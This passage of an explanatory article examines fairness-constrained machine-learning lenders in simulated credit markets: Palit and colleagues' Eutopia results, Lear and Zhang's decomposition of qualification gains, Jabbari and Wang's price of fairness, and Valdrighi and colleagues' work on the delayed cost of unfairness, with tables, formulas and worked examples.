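| Anticipating | equal opportunity | 7.4 ± 0.4 | 1,087 ± 332 | 4.0 |
| Anticipating | wealth gap, learned multiplier | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 72 ± 298 | 1.06 |
| Anticipating | wealth gap, fixed weight of 1.87 | 4.9 ± 0.6 | 46.5 ± 82 | 1.05 |
| Standard policy gradient | none | 1.1 ± 0.1 | 3,138 ± 125 | 10.4 |
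| Standard policy gradient | equal opportunity | 1.1 ± 0.1 | 3,155 ± 104 | 10.3 |
| Standard policy gradient | wealth gap, learned multiplier | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 745 ± 1,288 | 0.19 |
| Soft actor-critic | equal opportunity | 7.0 | 1,511 | 9.3 |
| Soft actor-critic | wealth gap, learned multiplier | 5.3 | 8 | 0.97 |

Equal opportunity made little difference to the anticipating learner. The learner met the limit early, the multiplier fell to its minimum within 40 episodes, and after that the lender behaved almost as if unconstrained. It approved 65% of applications from each group. But men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so the average man received 318 loans and the average woman 80. About a quarter of the men and a fifth of the women never received a loan.

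Palit and colleagues regard this as the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues described. It is milder, though, because women's wealth still grew under the equal-opportunity rule, and the rule left them slightly less far behind than profit maximisation did.

The paper's main result, the gap of 46.5, came from a lender that used a fixed weight of 1.87 throughout, according to an appendix, rather than a learned multiplier. With a learned multiplier, the gap was still small but profit fell to 1.3 million. The multiplier reached its cap of 10 by episode 545 and then moved back and forth between the cap and the minimum. As the earlier table shows, when the multiplier is at the cap, the lender's objective favors refusing the whole richer group and approving the whole poorer one, while at the minimum the lender ignores wealth. The bank that switched between policies A and B had the same problem. A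 fixed weight avoids these swings but, as with POCAR, enforces no limit. Palit and colleagues chose 1.87 because the learned multipliers for the two constraints crossed at that value during training.

The averages also make the groups look more equal than they were in a typical run, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If men finish 300 ahead in one run and women finish 200 ahead in another, the average gap is 50. For the learned multiplier, the average gap was 72, but the average size of the gap in a single run, regardless of which group was ahead, was 252. For the fixed weight, the average gap was 46.5, and the spread between seeds suggests a typical size of about 75. A gap of 75 is still less than a tenth of average wealth, which had grown by roughly 750 in each group.

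The outcome became much less predictable when Palit and colleagues doubled both the borrowers' gains and the effect of approvals on applications. The learned multiplier then left an average gap of 1,201, with a standard deviation of 1,193, so some runs kept the groups close together and others did not. The simulation also runs far longer than a lending relationship could. Nobody in it retired or died, and under the fixed weight the average person took out nearly 170 loans.

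### Is anticipation necessary?

Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term equity requires a learner that anticipates the population's response. But their standard policy-gradient learner did badly because, with no constraint or with an equal-opportunity constraint, it ended up approving nearly everyone, including the riskiest half of applicants. A learner doesn't need to predict who will apply later to reject unprofitable borrowers.

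Soft actor-critic, another standard learner, had no such difficulty. Under the wealth constraint it ended with a smaller gap and a higher profit than either version of the anticipating learner. Palit and colleagues leave it out of their main comparison because it settled on nearly the same cut-off whatever the constraint, and so could not show how different constraints change behaviour. That is a fair reason for not using it to compare constraints, but it doesn't rescue the claim that anticipation is necessary. (The paper gives no standard deviation for the gap of 8, which may also hide larger gaps in opposite directions.)

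The case for constraining wealth is stronger. All three learners ended with a much smaller gap under the wealth constraint than under equal opportunity, although standard policy gradient overcorrected and made women's wealth grow five times as fast as men's.

Learning is also easier in Eutopia than it would be for a bank. The lender is supposed to see repayment only for approved applicants, but its training reward uses every applicant's true default risk, which largely removes the selective labels problem.

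### Where a gain in qualification comes from

A gap in wealth or credit scores partly reflects changes that would have happened without the lender. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, by Jacob Lear and Lu Zhang, separates these changes from the lender's effects. A function $g(x,x')$ gives the gain in qualification when a person moves from state $x$ to state $x'$, and gains add up along a trajectory. *Qualification gain parity* requires both groups to have the same expected total gain $V_\pi$ under policy $\pi$.

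The decomposition uses two imaginary policies. The first, $\pi_0$, refuses everyone. Under the second, $\pi'$, people move through the same states as under the real policy, but each year counts only the gain they would have made without a loan. Then

$$V_\pi = \underbrace{(V_\pi - V_{\pi'})}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(V_{\pi'} - V_{\pi_0})}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{V_{\pi_0}}_{\text{spurious}}.$$

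Suppose that without a loan, a score of 1 stays the same, while a score of 2 or more rises by a point a year. A repaid loan raises a score of 1 to 2. Members of group A start at 1, receive and repay a loan in the first year, and get no loan in the second. Members of group B start at 2 and never get a loan.

| Part of the gain over two years | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 |
| Indirect | 1 | 0 |
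| Spurious | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

The loan raises A's score by one point directly and by another indirectly, because it moves A to a score that rises by itself. Parity holds, even though B improved without the lender's help. A is still one point behind B, because parity compares gains and ignores starting scores. Lear and Zhang offer a second version of parity that includes the initial difference by adding an imaginary round before the first.

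The direct effect is related to *benefit fairness*, a rule for individual decisions. This rule requires equal approval probabilities for people in different groups who have the same $\Delta(x)$, the extra gain that a person in state $x$ can expect from a loan. A group's direct effect is the total of approval probability times $\Delta(x)$ over the states its members pass through. If both groups pass through states with the same mix of benefits, benefit fairness makes their direct effects equal, so this short-term requirement need not conflict with long-term fairness. The two can conflict if the mix differs.

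Lear and Zhang tested the approach in three settings of D'Amour and colleagues' lending simulation. They subtracted a fixed multiple of the squared gap in gains from PPO's objective. The gap was smaller than with plain PPO or POCAR, and profit was fairly competitive. Adding a penalty for violations of benefit fairness tended to reduce profit. During training, the direct effect changed much more than the indirect one, so the lender narrowed the gap mainly through the immediate results of its loans. There was less sign of the slower investments that a cumulative constraint is also supposed to encourage.

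The choice of gain function matters a great deal. The experiments use the difference between the cubes of the scores, because progress is harder near the top. A rise from 6 to 7 therefore counts as 127 units, while a rise from 1 to 2 counts as only 7. If one person in the better-off group rises from 6 to 7, about 18 people in the other group have to rise from 1 to 2 to match that gain.

### The price of fairness

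The share of profit that a lender must give up to meet Jabbari and Wang's cap on the gap in mean scores is the *price of fairness*. If $\text{OPT}(I)$ is the highest attainable profit in a lending problem $I$, and $\text{Fair}(I)$ is the highest profit with the gap capped at $\alpha$, the price is

$$\max_I \left(1 - \frac{\text{Fair}(I)}{\text{OPT}(I)}\right).$$

This is a worst case, so a price near 1 means that the constraint eliminates nearly all the profit in some lending problem, possibly an unusual one.

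The single-round proof uses such a problem. Suppose everyone in group A is certain to repay, and repaying raises a score by 1. Members of group B have almost the same scores, but repay just often enough that lending to them earns nothing and hardly changes their average score. If the gap between the groups' average scores may be at most 0.05, the lender can lend to only about 5% of A and loses about 95% of its profit. It meets the limit by refusing members of A who would have repaid, and nobody in B benefits.

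For the lender that invests over many rounds, let $T_0$ be the number of rounds until everyone it serves has the top score, and $u^*$ the profit per person in each round after that. Let $U^+$ be the profit from a repaid loan and $U^-$ the negative profit from a default. Apart from a small permanent loss, the price over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{T_0}{T}\left(1 + \frac{U^+ - U^-}{u^*}\right).$$

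With $T_0 = 10$, $U^+ = u^* = 1$ and $U^- = -4$, this is $60/T$, or 10% over 600 rounds and 1% over 6,000. The permanent loss comes from borrowers who default, because the policy in the proof never lends to them again.

Besides near-certain repayment, the result requires that each repaid loan cut a borrower's chance of default by at least two thirds and that borrowers with the top score always repay. The lender never lends to people who would probably lose it money and see their scores fall. Their scores stay low, so the tolerance $\alpha$ has to be large enough to cover what they contribute to either group's mean.

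The proof also relies on an assumption that Jabbari and Wang do not state, that the borrowers who reach the top score cancel out between the groups. This is true only if the lender serves the same share of each group. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and 90% of group A and 60% of group B score 80 and are almost certain to repay. Everyone else scores 20 and never gets a loan. The means are 74 and 56, a gap of 18. Investment raises every 80 to 100, so the means become 92 and 68 and the gap widens to 24. To keep the gap within 10 when the groups are equally large, the lender would have to turn away more than three quarters of A's good borrowers for nearly the whole horizon and lose almost half its profit. A long horizon does not solve this problem. Disadvantaged groups often do have more people whom lenders never serve.

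### Why the loss in Eutopia lasted

The fixed-weight lender in Eutopia earned a third less than the unconstrained one, even after 3,000 episodes. This is compatible with Jabbari and Wang's theorem because in their model a repaid loan makes the borrower more likely to repay the next one, so unprofitable borrowers become profitable. In Eutopia, default risk never changes, so lending to a borrower with a 19% risk always loses money on average.

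Scores also have a maximum, and the gap between the people served closes by itself once they reach it. But wealth in Eutopia can grow without limit, and the wealthier group applies more often, so the lender has to keep correcting the gap.

The equal-opportunity lender earned almost as much as the unconstrained one. Compared with it, the fixed-weight lender made about 16% fewer loans and earned 19% less per loan. Part of the drop in volume may come from the application formula. When men and women are equally wealthy, their base application rates add up to 16. If men are four times as wealthy, their rate is 17.6 and the women's stops at a minimum of 2, for a total of 19.6. Inequality therefore brings the lender more applications, but only because of the minimum that Palit and colleagues chose.

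The price of fairness also compares the *best* policies with and without the constraint, and learned policies may fall short of these. Because men and women in Eutopia have the same default risks, a lender that kept their wealth equal could in principle use the most profitable cut-off for both. Soft actor-critic earned only about a quarter less profit under the wealth constraint than under equal opportunity, and the true price of fairness in Eutopia could be even lower.

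### When a fairer rule pays for itself

A fairer rule can sometimes leave the lender better off after a single round of feedback. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, consider a lender that chooses its cut-offs from today's data by minimising

$$(1-w)\times\text{lender's loss} + w\times\text{unfairness}.$$

The same cut-offs then apply to the population changed by the first decisions. The question is whether a higher weight $w$ can make either the lender or the applicants better off without making the other worse off.

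Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 5. The lender breaks even on an applicant with a 5/6 chance of repaying. If that applicant repays, their chance rises to 90%, and the next loan earns 0.4 on average. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Approving them therefore costs nothing today and is worth $\tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.4 = 0.33$ in the next round, while refusing them is worth nothing. A lender that looks only at today's data has no reason to approve applicants below the break-even point, but a small weight on fairness leads it to do so.

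Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that applicant less costly to the lender than a refusal would, every weight below some positive level is worse than a higher one. The result applies to John Rawls's sense of fairness, which here means reducing the worse-off group's loss. A rule that equalises the groups' losses can also lower approvals in the better-off group, so it needs the lender to gain more on one group than it loses on the other.

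They tested this on the credit scores that Liu and colleagues used, where a default again lowered a score by 150 points. When repayment raised the score by 37.5, 75 or 150 points, every weight on fairness below about 0.09, 0.19 or 0.27, respectively, was worse than some higher weight. At those three weights, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550, while the cut-off for white applicants did not change. Under a rule that equalised approval rates, the cut-off for white applicants rose to as high as 700, and the lender's later losses were lowest with no weight on fairness.

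The comparison counts the lender's losses only in the second round. Loans far below the break-even point lose money in the first round, and the lender might not recover it in the second. A lender that planned two rounds ahead would make the worthwhile loans even with no weight on fairness, so correcting the lender's short-sightedness accounts for much of the benefit.

An improvement for the lender may also come at the applicants' expense. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repayment never raises a score and default lowers it by 150 points. They judged the lender by accuracy, which counts refusing someone who would repay as a mistake. As the weight on fairness rose, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default. These applicants' scores fell, the lender correctly refused more of them in the next round, and its accuracy improved. Measured fairness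 also improved because approvals were still higher than before, but Black applicants' average chance of repayment fell.
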